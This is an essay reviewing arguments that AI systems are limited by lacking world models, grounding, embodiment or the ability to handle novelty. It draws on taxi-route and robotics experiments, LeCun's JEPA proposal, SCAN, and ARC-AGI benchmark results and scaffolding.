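In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) argue that legal moves are weak evidence of a world model. In a version of Connect Four where the grid is 1,000 rows high and the players just fill the columns, a program could pick columns at random, with no information about the grid, and its move would be legal more than 99 per cent of the time because columns are rarely full.

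For a harder test, they trained transformers on taxi routes through Manhattan. Each route consisted of an origin, a destination and a series of compass directions such as "north" or "south-west". One model learned from shortest routes, another from routes that would be shortest if the street lengths were slightly different, and a third from random routes. All three almost always predicted legal turns. The first model found the shortest route for 97 per cent of new journeys.

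The researchers then introduced detours. At each turn, they had some chance of replacing the model's choice with a random legal one that still left a way to reach the destination. The table gives the share of routes that were still valid.

| Training routes | No detours | 1% chance per turn | 10% chance per turn | 50% chance per turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest, with altered street lengths | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
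| Random wandering | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% |

Even the third model seemed to have a poor map. When the researchers tried to reconstruct the streets from its routes, they got streets pointing in impossible directions and crossing over one another. The model also failed a consistency test about half the time. The test checked whether it allowed the same onward routes after two different routes had led to the same corner, with the same destination. Vafa and colleagues concluded that all their models were far from having recovered the map of Manhattan.

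Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked inside the model trained on random wandering and concluded instead that it had an accurate map and used it, together with a kind of compass that tracked the direction of the destination. For 99.6 per cent of intersections, they could tell from the model's internal state when the taxi was there, with at least 90 per cent accuracy. They also ran an intervention like the one in Othello, changing the recorded position to an intersection next to the destination. For 94 per cent of intersections, the model usually responded with the correct turn from the new position.

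Its mistakes came from losing track of the taxi's position. The network represents more than 4,500 intersections in a few hundred dimensions, so their representations overlap and interfere. When the taxi has driven a long way but is still far from its destination, which is very rare in training, the signal for its true position weakens and the signal for another intersection can overpower it. The model then makes a turn that would be legal elsewhere. When Beckmann and colleagues artificially strengthened the correct position after every move, the share of long journeys without an illegal turn rose from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent. Success on their detour test rose from 63 to 72 per cent, so much of that problem remained.

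The model trained on shortest routes did lack a good map. Changing its recorded position usually produced the right turn for only 15 per cent of intersections. But it had a sense of direction, which probably explains both its skill and its failure. A sense of direction and knowledge of how efficient routes usually go are enough until a forced turn puts the taxi somewhere no efficient route would take it.

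This comparison counts against grounding as the explanation. None of the models had ever had contact with a street, so all were equally ungrounded, yet only one learned the map. The second and third models were even the same size. What separated them was their training data, since random wandering covers far more of the situations a driver might get into. (There was also more of it, which may have helped.)

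These taxi models are small and use a design from 2019. Vafa and colleagues also tested full language models of the time on logic puzzles about seating three people. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single answer, but when two sets of clues left the same arrangements open, it often gave inconsistent answers about which further clues were possible. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so its results are weak evidence about today's models.

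### How words might get their reference

Defenders of language models have several accounts of how a model's words could be about the world. The question is difficult partly because "grounding" has several meanings. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) reports that Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five, including referential grounding, which links a word to the thing it stands for, and sensorimotor grounding, which links it to perception and action. A system could have the first without the second, as people do when they talk about Napoleon or quarks.

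On one account, models inherit reference from human writers, who had already connected the words to things. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) accepts that writers made these connections, but argues that models bypass the grounding problem rather than solve it, and that they can only lose meaning from the text, by making things up. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) suggests instead that the right patterns of words, caused in the right way, may be all that grounding requires. *Understanding AI* (2024) also credits models with an elementary understanding, partly because large bodies of text mirror the world. Which of them is right hardly matters for a forecast, because all three are compatible with text carrying a great deal of usable information about the world, and the Othello and taxi experiments show that a network can extract it.

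Feedback during training offers another route to meaning. Bender and Koller argue that a model trained on all the Java code on the website GitHub could not learn what programs do if it never saw one run. Colleagues pointed out that this code includes unit tests, which specify the output a program should give for a particular input. Bender and Koller conceded that a learner able to interpret these tests would have partial grounding. Reinforcement learning on programming tasks provides much more grounding, because a computer runs the model's code and scores the result. By Bender and Koller's own standard, their argument doesn't cover a model trained this way.

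The argument also doesn't cover models that learn from pictures paired with words. In another of their examples, a system has studied English text and unlabelled photographs separately, and must say how many dogs in a picture are jumping. They accept that training on text and photographs together could supply some of what is missing, and developers now routinely train models that way. In *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025) traced how models come to connect words with what they refer to. They found that attention mechanisms in a model's middle layers gather information about the surroundings and use it to predict the right word, even though nobody had trained the models specifically for grounding. They found the same in conversations that included images.

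Tools matter even more for agents. Bender and Koller say that language can be about abstract worlds, such as computer file systems. An agent with a command line can open a file, change it and see the result, so its use of the word "file" is connected to actual files, whether or not it understands "coconut".

### Language as something people do together

Birhane and McGann (2024) argue in *Large Models of What?* that engineers wrongly assume that a language is a complete, stable thing and that data can capture all of it. They belong to the enactive tradition in cognitive science, which treats the mind as the activity of a living body coping with its surroundings, and they see language as a practice. At a job interview, for example, a candidate has to manage tone, gesture, the expectations of the setting and what to leave unsaid, all in response to someone who is doing the same.

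They identify three features of human language that models lack: embodiment, participation in a shared activity, and precariousness, meaning that the speaker has something to lose. Precariousness extends the biological argument about self-maintaining cells to social life. Adding images and tools would not give a model something to lose. They conclude that language models in their present form cannot be linguistic agents in the way people are.

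That may be true, but their own analogy shows why it doesn't limit performance. They compare language models to aircraft and say we learn nothing important about how hummingbirds fly from an Airbus. But an Airbus can fly and carry passengers without flying the way a hummingbird does.

Two of their observations do have practical consequences. They discuss "algospeak", the coded wording people invent to evade automated moderation on social media. This wording changes with use, so a model with fixed training data will miss the latest terms unless it can look them up. They also note that models perform poorly in languages outside the dominant few. In both cases the model has seen too little of the relevant language, and more text would help.

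### Failures that lack of grounding might explain

A text model without tools or a camera can't tell whether a file still exists or what is on the table in front of the user. The grounding argument correctly predicts these failures, and access to a command line or a camera largely removes them. The mistakes that agents still make with these tools are harder cases.

A lack of grounding can't be used to predict which of a model's answers will be wrong, even for invented facts, the errors most tempting to blame on it. If a model's words are ungrounded, they are just as ungrounded when it gives the right answer. The amount of training data on the subject and the agent's ability to check its answer are better predictors.

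Agents also lose track of long jobs. The taxi model trained on random wandering suggests one way this can happen. It had a good map but went wrong when it lost its position on it. Strengthening its record of where it was helped, but giving such a model a richer connection to the world would not obviously help. Nobody has shown that large agents fail for the same reason, but the example shows that a system can behave as if it doesn't understand its surroundings when it has actually lost track of its position in them.

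The argument still has some force for tasks that depend on information rarely recorded in text, images or feedback, such as how hard to grip a wet glass. AI systems will probably perform poorly on these tasks until someone collects the data. For agents that work through software, a shortage of relevant data or feedback predicts every current failure that a lack of grounding predicts, and does so more precisely.

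## The argument that intelligence needs a body

People learn how tightly to grip a wet glass by handling one. Some critics think most of human intelligence is learned this way, and that a machine can get it only through embodiment, which means having a body that senses and acts in the physical world.

### Dreyfus, Brooks and Moravec

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made the argument famous in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), when AI researchers were writing programs that applied explicit rules to stored facts. He thought that people mostly get by on skilled coping, responding directly to a situation without consulting rules. A learner driver changes gear at the speed the instructor named, while an experienced driver changes by feel and may be unable to say what she is responding to. Adding more rules to a program wouldn't help, because each would need another rule for when to apply it, a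 regress much like Jaeger's. Dreyfus thought people escape the regress because their bodies and needs make some things in a situation stand out to them from the start.

Dreyfus was largely right about the limits of hand-written rules. Machine vision and speech recognition improved greatly once engineers stopped writing rules and trained neural networks on examples. But this also weakened his case against machines, since a trained network can do these tasks without anyone having written the rules. In the 1992 edition of his book, retitled *What Computers Still Can't Do*, he accepted that networks avoid his original objection. He now argued that a network would generalise as people do only if it had human needs and a human-like body, but he had much less evidence for this claim.

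Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, tried to build intelligence by starting with machines that could sense and move. In *Intelligence without Representation* (1991), he pointed out that evolution took far longer to produce movement and sensing than reasoning, and inferred that reasoning would be fairly simple to add once a machine could get about. He built his robots' control systems in layers, each connecting sensors to motors. The lowest layer kept the robot from hitting things, the next made it wander, and the next sent it towards distant places. The robots had no central map or plan, because Brooks held that "the world is its own best model". One robot, Herbert, collected empty drinks cans from MIT offices, and a company Brooks co-founded later sold millions of robot vacuum cleaners.

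Nobody has built language or long-range planning from such layers. Those abilities appeared in systems that had never moved anything, whereas Brooks expected movement to come first. The theorem that general agents contain world models also counts against doing without internal models, at least in the simplified setting where it holds.

Hans Moravec, another roboticist, had described the pattern in *Mind Children* (1988). He observed that computers could match adults on intelligence tests or at draughts far more easily than they could perceive and move like a one-year-old. He argued that this was because evolution had refined perception and movement over hundreds of millions of years, whereas abstract reasoning is so recent that people do it badly and therefore find it impressive.

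Critics often cite Moravec's paradox as a reason to doubt AI, but Moravec himself expected computers to match people within decades. The paradox also counts against the view that reasoning depends on bodily skill, because a machine that can reason well while moving badly doesn't need that skill to reason.

### Physical skill and abstract thought

The argument contains two claims that need different evidence. The first is that a system can do physical work well only if it has a body or learns from the experience of one. The second is that a system without a body will also reason and plan badly in work that isn't physical, such as programming or mathematics.

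If general intelligence is defined to include both physical work and desk work, it is easy to confuse the claim that AI needs a body for one with the claim that it needs a body for the other. Benjamin Spiegel's *AGI Is Not Multimodal* (The Gradient, 2025) does this when it says that true artificial general intelligence must be able to repair a car, untie a knot and prepare food. Spiegel correctly observes that two people can play Othello with pen and paper but can't sweep a floor that way, which is a good reason not to infer too much about robots from the Othello experiments. But a system that can't sweep a floor might still be able to run a company's accounts.

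Tan and Jaiswal (2023) concede in *The Path to AGI Goes through Embodiment* that AI has reached human level at many intellectual tasks without a body. They still think general intelligence requires a body, because even abstract plans have to respect physical limits. A route across a building is feasible only if the ceilings are high enough and the floors can take the load. They also argue that any explanation of why a banana is ripe enough to eat ultimately depends on somebody having eaten a banana of that colour.

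Their examples show that someone has to measure the ceiling and taste the banana, but not that the planner has to do it. Structural engineers use other people's measurements to approve floors they have never stood on. A planner without a body will fail where nobody has recorded the relevant facts, which is a narrower problem than being unable to plan.

### LeCun's case against learning from text

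Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for his work on neural networks, and was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he accepts that language models are useful and handle sequences of symbols well. But in a lecture quoted by Fortune (2026), he called them "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world".

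Yann LeCun set out his reasons in a September 2026 keynote at ECCV, a computer-vision conference, which the Chinese technology site Leiphone published as *Yann LeCun 万字演讲*. He began with how slowly machines learn. A 17-year-old learns to drive in about 20 hours, while companies with billions of hours of driving data still can't build a car that drives itself everywhere. A ten-year-old can clear the table and load a dishwasher the first time someone asks, and no robot can. LeCun therefore measures intelligence by how quickly a system learns new tasks and how wide a range of tasks it can learn quickly.

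He thinks children learn faster because they already know how the world works, mostly from watching it. He compares the data. A large language model trains on about 30 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words), which comes to roughly $10^{14}$ bytes and would take a person 400,000 years to read. A child's two optic nerves have about two million fibres, each carrying about one byte a second. By the age of four a child has been awake for perhaps 16,000 hours. (The published transcript has 60,000, but four years contain only about 35,000.) That gives

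$$2\times10^{6} \times 1\ \text{byte/s} \times 16{,}000\ \text{h} \times 3{,}600\ \text{s/h} \approx 1.2\times10^{14}\ \text{bytes}.$$

So a four-year-old has taken in about as much data as a language model. LeCun concludes that text alone can never produce human-level intelligence.

The calculation doesn't establish that, because it shows only that the two amounts of data are similar. People may learn more or less from a byte of text than from a byte of video, depending on what they want to learn. People who are blind from birth receive none of this visual data and still learn to reason and plan. The comparison does support the weaker claim that video contains an enormous amount of information that nobody has put into words.

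LeCun's objection to the training method is more technical. A language model chooses the next token from a fixed list, so it can give every possibility a probability. No such list could cover all the possible next frames of a video. Much of what will appear also depends on things the camera hasn't seen, such as whether someone is about to walk in. Suppose a network must name a single next frame $\hat{y}$, given the video so far $x$, and training penalises its squared distance from the real frame $y$. Its best answer is the average of everything that might happen:

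$$\arg\min_{\hat{y}}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\lVert y-\hat{y}\rVert^2 \mid x\big] = \mathbb{E}[y \mid x]$$

If a person is equally likely to step left or right, the average of the possible next frames shows a faint image of the person on each side. LeCun concludes that trying to predict pixels is a mistake.

However, diffusion models can predict in pixels without the blur. A diffusion model starts from random noise and refines it into one plausible picture, so different noise produces different futures and the model never has to average them. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) describes a model of this kind that generates up to a minute of detailed video, keeps the scene consistent in three dimensions and improves with more computing power.

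LeCun can still object that generative models are wasteful, since a robot reaching for a cup doesn't need to know how every leaf outside the window will move. Pascale Fung, who co-founded a company with him, claims his alternative has a structural advantage over these models, according to 雷峰网's *AMI Labs 冯雁*. One measured advantage is speed. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) reports that a robot using LeCun's approach took about 16 seconds to plan each action, compared with about four minutes for a planner that generated pixels.

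LeCun thinks AI lacks a world model learned from sensory data. Learning one doesn't strictly require a body, because a system could get much of that data from video that people have filmed. Tan and Jaiswal noticed that his work on world models hardly mentions embodiment, and he himself stresses that babies learn a great deal in their first three months, when they can barely grasp anything.

### How a joint-embedding predictive architecture works

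LeCun proposed his alternative, the joint-embedding predictive architecture or JEPA, in 2022. It predicts a summary of what will happen and leaves out the detail. In a version for robots, training works like this:

1. An encoder turns a camera image into a list of numbers, called an embedding.
2. A predictor takes that embedding and an action, such as moving the arm left, and predicts the embedding of the next image.
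3. The encoder processes the image that the camera actually recorded next.
4. An algorithm adjusts the network to bring the predicted embedding closer to the real one.

Because the system never has to redraw the picture, the encoder can drop details that nobody could predict. But it can also cheat. If the encoder gives every image the same embedding, the prediction is always perfect and completely useless, a failure that *AD-E2E-JEPA* (2026) describes as representation collapse. Designers prevent it by adding a penalty, as in the training objective in *Flow Policies as Actions of Skill-Level World Models* (2026), which in simplified notation is

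$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert P(E(o_k), a_k) - E(o_{k+1})\big\rVert^2 + \lambda R(E).$$

Here $o_k$ is the observation at step $k$, $a_k$ the action, $E$ the encoder and $P$ the predictor. The first term is the prediction error. The second, $R(E)$, grows when the embeddings bunch together, and $\lambda$ sets its weight.

The user gives the robot a picture of the desired result, such as a cup on a shelf. The system encodes the picture, uses the predictor to test many sequences of actions, and picks the one whose predicted final embedding is closest to the goal picture's. One common search method starts with random sequences, keeps the best few, samples new ones near them and repeats. The robot carries out the first action or two, takes a new picture and plans again.

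LeCun thinks language models lack this ability. He told an interviewer that they "can't predict the consequences of their actions", a remark that Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) repeats. (His argument that errors pile up as a model generates text is a separate objection.) Angjoo Kanazawa, a computer scientist at Berkeley, disagrees about what is missing. In Scientific American's *The next AI revolution could start with world models*, she says that a language model "already has a very good world model", though nobody understands how it works. She thinks it lacks a way to update its understanding from a continuous stream of input. The Othello and taxi experiments give some support to her claim that language models have world models, but only for small worlds.

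### What AMI Labs has shown

LeCun left Meta to found AMI Labs, which aims to build systems that understand the real world, remember, reason and plan. In March 2026 it announced $1.03 billion in first-round funding. Tech Times reported in June that it had no product and roughly a dozen staff. Begeek's *World models* (2026) reports that in September its co-founder Michael Rabbat said the company was still researching and building, and gave no timetable. VentureBeat describes a partnership with the healthcare company Nabla to simulate busy medical settings.

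Investors take the idea behind AMI Labs seriously, but the company has not yet shown publicly that its systems can do anything a rival's can't. The useful evidence about JEPA comes from Meta and universities.

Meta trained V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of internet video and then on only 62 hours of robot data. According to *From Generation to Simulation*, the model could then control a type of robot arm in a setting from which it had no data. That fits LeCun's account of the teenage driver, who also needs little practice after years of watching. But the model was far less skilled than a teenager, and it took 16 seconds to compute each movement, which is too slow for most chores.

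### How well robots do

In *RoboJEPA* (2026), Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, mainly at Meta, ran the largest test so far of whether this approach improves with scale. They kept an existing video encoder fixed and trained predictors ranging from 22 million to 8 billion parameters. Their data included 6,692 hours of robot actions from 12 kinds of robot.

In a simulated kitchen, abilities appeared in a regular order as training computation increased. Models could move the arm to a chosen position after about $10^{20}$ arithmetic operations of training, and could do so while holding an object after about three times as many. Moving the arm around an obstacle took about $10^{21}$ operations, and pushing an object towards a target took about $10^{22}$. The last two tasks used the same method, so someone who had tested only the smaller models might have wrongly concluded that pushing objects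 needed a new ingredient rather than more training.

The researchers then tried the models on a real robot arm, giving each a single picture of the finished task. They also tested π0-FAST and π0.5, two vision-language-action models from the company Physical Intelligence that take written instructions. Vision-language-action models extend models trained on text and images to output movements.

| Model | Goal given as | Grasp an object | Lift it | Pick it up and place it |
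|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0-FAST | Text | 22% | 12% | 40% |
| π0.5 | Text | 5% | 0% | 53% |
| RoboJEPA, 4 billion | Picture | 60% | 30% | 21% |
| RoboJEPA, 8 billion | Picture | 67% | 50% | 27% |

A household robot that dropped or missed the plate three times in four would be useless. These figures support LeCun's view that physical skill is far behind, but not so much his proposed remedy, because the rival models, whose design derives from language models, did best on the hardest task. Zholus and colleagues suspect that the rivals did badly at lifting because the word "lift" is rare in their training data, and warn that differences in instructions and training make a direct comparison unfair.

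More computing power may not be enough on its own. The largest models' prediction error was close to the lowest level implied by the researchers' trend for that training method and data. The researchers lowered this limit by training models to predict ten steps ahead instead of two and by adding sharper images.

Distant goals are still a problem even in simulation. Fu, Siebert and colleagues (2026), in *LeWAM*, trained a small JEPA to predict the results of actions and also to suggest actions like those in its training data. Over ten simulated tasks it reached the goal 93.5 per cent of the time, against 50.9 per cent for an earlier JEPA that searched from random actions. Most of those goals were 25 steps away. When the goal was 100 steps away, on four of the tasks, the new model's success rate fell to 46.2 per cent, against 10.9 per cent for the earlier one. Learning what demonstrators tend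 to do helped the planner a great deal, so a predictive world model may work best combined with the imitation learning that LeCun criticises.

### Self-driving cars

Driving is the physical skill at which machines have come furthest outside factories. Driverless cars run by Waymo, a sister company of Google, give more than half a million rides a week. Waymo analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82 per cent fewer crashes causing injury than comparable human drivers, according to the Fortune article *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026).

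The same article reports that on 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a stretch closed for construction and one tried to get round highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo, which says nobody was hurt and nothing was hit, then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. Its cars continued to operate on city streets.

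Dreyfus would have recognised this failure. The cars could steer and brake well, but they misjudged an unusual situation that most human drivers would have understood at once. They had bodies, in the sense of wheels, cameras and other sensors, and a great deal of experience on the road, so having a body is evidently not enough to give a system that kind of judgement. The crash figures also show that a machine can be much safer than people overall at a physical skill and still lack an ability that people find easy.

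LeCun instead replies that the most capable self-driving cars depend on a lot of hand engineering, including explicit world models, and didn't learn to drive just by imitating people. That is a fair point against anyone who thinks imitation alone will solve robotics, but it doesn't show a limit on what machines will be able to do, since engineers can build in whatever works.

Slow learning is also less of a problem for a company than for a person. Waymo can copy what one system has learned into every car it owns, while every teenager has to put in the 20 hours. This advantage shrinks when each workplace is different. Roads have standard markings and published laws, but every kitchen is laid out differently, and a robot may have to learn each one separately. This is probably the best reason to expect household robots to arrive later than robot taxis.

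### Reasoning without a body

The claim that abstract thought needs a body has fared much worse. Systems with no body write software and do mathematics, as LeCun himself says. GeekRadar reported in December 2026 that an internal OpenAI model had disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem about the shapes of spaces with four dimensions, one more than any human or machine has experienced through a body.

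The claim's best support in mathematics had come from George Lakoff and Rafael Núñez, who argued in *Where Mathematics Comes From* (2000) that people build mathematical ideas out of bodily experience, so that arithmetic grows out of collecting objects and the idea of a set out of putting things in containers. They may be right about people, in which case language models have learned from ideas that people with bodies worked out and wrote down. Bodies would then be part of the history of AI's abilities, but a new system wouldn't need a body of its own. To predict a limit, a critic would have to show that the ideas learned from people stop being enough at some point, and AI's results in mathematics so far give no sign of that.

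The record in software is more mixed. FrontierCode 2.0, a test from the company Cognition, grades AI-written changes to programs on whether the people who maintain the project would accept them. The best score that Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) was 49.1 per cent. The model therefore still fell well short of what maintainers want, but it is hard to see how a body would help it. Information about the project and its maintainers' standards would be much more useful.

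LeCun answers such successes by saying that a system trained in advance to do a task is following a recipe, and that intelligence means coping with a task it has not practised. But that can't explain how a system solved an open problem. His definition does identify a real difference between people and machines in how much data they need to learn something new, but it doesn't connect that difference to having a body.

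### What would settle it

Tan and Jaiswal propose having an AI system operate a robot among people, in uncontrolled conditions, for a long time, which they say would convince most researchers. With some additions to measure learning speed, this demonstration would also be a good test of the physical-skill claim.

To test whether machines can acquire physical skill as people do, researchers could put a household robot in homes it has never seen and have someone in each home show it a chore that was not in its training, such as folding an unusual pushchair. They would count how many demonstrations and attempts the robot needs, compare that with the number needed by an adult who has never done the chore, and check a month later whether the robot can still do it without breaking anything. If the robot learned about as fast as the adult across many chores, that would end the dispute. If robots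 still failed after collecting as much varied experience as language models have text, that would be strong evidence that current designs lack something.

The winning robot's design would test LeCun's more specific claim about architecture. If a robot built on a language model passed first, he would have been wrong that such models are a dead end for physical work. He would have been right if robots using JEPA passed while the others stalled with the same data and computing power.

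A different experiment would test whether a body helps abstract thought. Researchers could train two copies of the same model with equal computation, one with extensive practice controlling a robot and the other with more text and software practice, then compare them on long programming projects and unfamiliar mathematics. If the abstract-thought claim is right, the copy with robot experience should keep improving after the other has stopped.

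## The argument that neural networks cannot handle what is new

LeCun's complaint that trained systems only follow recipes is a version of a much older one. Since the 1980s, some cognitive scientists have argued that neural networks can't handle anything really new because they lack symbols and rules. On this view, a network learns what its examples have in common and does well on similar cases, whereas a person can work out a rule from a few examples and apply it to cases that look quite different.

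### Symbols and rules

The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn gave the argument its classic form in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988). They observed that anyone who can think "John loves Mary" can also think "Mary loves John", a property they called systematicity. People who know a language can likewise say both sentences, while a tourist who has memorised a phrase book may be able to say only one.

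They explained it by the structure of thoughts. If the mind builds "John loves Mary" by using a rule to combine separate symbols for John, Mary and loving, the same symbols and rule also produce "Mary loves John". In a neural network, one unit might stand for the whole of the first thought and another for the whole of the second. A designer could include one and leave out the other, so a network might be systematic but wouldn't have to be.

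Fodor and Pylyshyn also said that a network that did combine symbols by rules would just be a symbolic machine built from network parts. This makes their position hard to refute, but weakens it as an argument that networks lack an essential ingredient, because a system that has learned to be systematic can do tasks that require systematicity, even if nothing in its design guaranteed that it would.

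The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus used the argument to predict how networks would behave. In experiments he discusses in *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), he trained small networks to copy binary numbers but showed them only even numbers, which end in 0. Given an odd number such as 1111, a network typically output 1110. People who see the same examples usually guess that the task is to copy. The networks failed because each output unit learned separately. The unit for the last digit had been trained only to produce 0, and what the other units learned about copying did not affect it.

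Marcus concluded that a mind needs variables, placeholders like the $x$ in "for any $x$, output $x$". He thought even babies have them. In 1999 he and his colleagues played seven-month-olds strings of syllables such as "ga ti ga". Afterwards, the babies reacted differently to strings of new syllables that followed the same pattern ("wo fe wo") than to strings that followed another one ("wo fe fe").

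He was right about those networks. Unlike them, the transformer applies the same weights at every position, and its attention mechanism can copy almost any word from one place to another. So it doesn't necessarily share their failure on odd numbers.

### Learning to "jump twice"

Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni introduced a larger test called SCAN in *Generalization without systematicity* (2017, formally published in 2018). A network reads a command in a miniature language and writes out the actions. For "jump twice and run", the right answer is JUMP JUMP RUN.

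In the most revealing version, the network saw "jump" only by itself during training, but saw other verbs in many commands, such as "run twice". It then had to carry out "jump twice". Anyone who knows what "jump" and "twice" mean can do this without an example. *Linguistic generalization and compositionality in modern artificial neural networks* (2019) reports that recurrent networks, the leading design for such tasks at the time, averaged 100 per cent accuracy when the test commands were a random sample of all commands, but only 12.5 per cent on new commands with "jump". *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018) traces the failure to the networks' representation of the new verb, which wasn't close to those of "run" and "look", so the networks couldn't use what they had learned about those verbs.

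Bastings, Baroni and colleagues (2018) found in *Jump to better conclusions* that SCAN didn't always measure the kind of generalisation it was meant to. Some networks that had done well on SCAN did badly on the reverse task, working out the command from the actions.

Lake and Baroni returned to the problem in 2023, in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*. They trained a standard transformer on a long series of small puzzles in which the meanings of words changed, so that "jump" might mean walking in one puzzle and something else in the next. The network could not rely on memorised meanings and had to learn how to combine words from the few examples in each puzzle. It then got more than 99 per cent of the "jump" commands right. On a similar task with invented words, it did about as well as people and made some of the same mistakes. But it failed completely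 when a command required a longer sequence of actions than any in its training.

The 2023 network combined familiar words in new ways without explicit rules or variables, so a network doesn't need built-in symbols to do this. Fodor and Pylyshyn's narrower point still holds, since the ability didn't come automatically. Lake and Baroni had to design the training to produce it, and even then it didn't extend to longer commands.

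### Skill and the speed of acquiring it

François Chollet, then a software engineer at Google, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that AI researchers were wrong to measure intelligence by skill, meaning how well a system does a particular task. Developers can reach almost any level of skill with enough practice data or built-in knowledge, and the resulting system may be useless at anything else. A program that beats every human at Go can't play draughts. Chollet proposed to measure intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and how much experience it gets. Efficiency has to be part of the definition because, as Case and Danger point out in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, blind trial and error could solve any task given unlimited resources.

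Chollet based a test called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now ARC-AGI, on this idea. Each task has its own rule, so nobody can prepare by memorising answers. The rules use only concepts that nearly everyone has from early childhood, such as objects, counting, and the difference between inside and outside.

A task in the first version consists of a few pairs of coloured grids, each showing a "before" and an "after". In one task, the "before" grids contain green lines on a black background, and in the "after" grids every area that the green lines enclose has turned yellow. The solver has to infer the rule and draw the "after" for a new grid. It takes people about 30 seconds on average, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

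ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, keeps the grids but combines several rules or uses shapes as symbols. In one task, part of the grid is a key that shows which colour goes with each number of holes, and the solver uses it to recolour the other shapes. These tasks take people about five minutes.

ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, replaces the grids with short video games that come with no instructions and no stated goal. One of them is a maze with guards and moving patrols. The player has to find out what the controls do, what is dangerous and what counts as winning. If a typical successful player finishes a level in $h$ actions and the AI system needs $a$, its score for that level is

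$$\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

up to a cap, and later levels count for more. A system that takes 100 actions where a person takes 10 therefore scores 1 per cent.

Language models scored poorly on the first version of ARC-AGI for years. In December 2024 Chollet wrote that scores had taken four years to rise from 0 per cent with GPT-3 to 5 per cent with GPT-4o, and that OpenAI's o3 had now reached 75.7 per cent (quoted in Willison, 2024). Models took only about six months to score well on the third version. Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, put the best verified score at 0.51 per cent in March 2026 and 7.78 per cent in July. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 or 99.9 per cent depending on the software around it, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Faisal (2026) summarises the latest results, released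 on 4 December, in *ARC Prize 2026*.

| Date | Test | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | ARC-AGI-1 | GPT-3 | 0% |
| 2020 | ARC-AGI-1 | Competition winner | about 20% |
| 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | GPT-4o | 5% |
| 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | Best competition entry | 55.5% |
| December 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | o3 | 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times the computation |
| 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | Competition winner | 24% |
| December 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | Competition winner | 91.25% |
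| March 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| July 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| September 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7%, or 99.9% with its reasoning kept |
| December 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% |
| December 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3%, or 100% with its reasoning kept |

### Where the gains came from

The 2020 winner hardly learned anything. It searched by brute force through combinations of hand-written operations for a program that turned each "before" into its "after". During the 2024 competition the best score rose from 33 to 55.5 per cent, according to ARC Prize (2024). The breakthrough that year was test-time training, which adjusts a network's weights using the few examples in the task being solved. OpenAI's o3 relied on training the model to reason step by step, and its training included the public practice tasks. Giving it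 172 times as much computation added only about 12 points. According to the foundation's paper, language models without such reasoning still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026, so Chollet's early scepticism about them has held up well.

Some of the later progress was the kind he had warned about, in which skill comes from extensive training on similar tasks. A developer can have a model invent millions of ARC-like puzzles, check the solutions automatically and train on the reasoning that worked. The foundation believes something like this happened, whether or not anyone intended it. When it tested Google's Gemini 3, the model's reasoning used ARC's own number codes for colours, 3 for green and 6 for magenta, although the prompt had not mentioned them.

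The foundation therefore made the private games in ARC-AGI-3 deliberately unlike the public ones. Better models and better memory raised scores on the private games. ARC Prize's standard software lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. With that minimal help, the best score rose from 7.8 per cent in July to 62.7 per cent in September, and most of that gain must have come from the model. Software that preserves Astra's private reasoning between moves and condenses long histories then raised the score to 99.9 per cent.

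That software contained nothing about the games, so Constantin's (2026) headline, *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, gives it too much credit ("harness" is another word for scaffolding). OpenAI had run into the same problem with GPT-5.6 Sol. 凤凰网's *OpenAI两项改进让GPT-5.6 Sol在AI基准ARC-AGI-3上提分188%* (2026) explains that the official software threw away the model's reasoning after every move and dropped its earliest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. Forgetting the reasons for each move would make a person play badly too. Fixing both problems raised the model's score from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, while it wrote about a sixth as much.

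By contrast, people have tailored some scaffolding to particular games. The foundation hired researchers to write scaffolding after seeing three of the public games, then tested it on the rest. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 per cent in a variant of one game, but in another the model scored 0 with or without it. The first result presumably owes more to the researchers' intelligence than to the model's.

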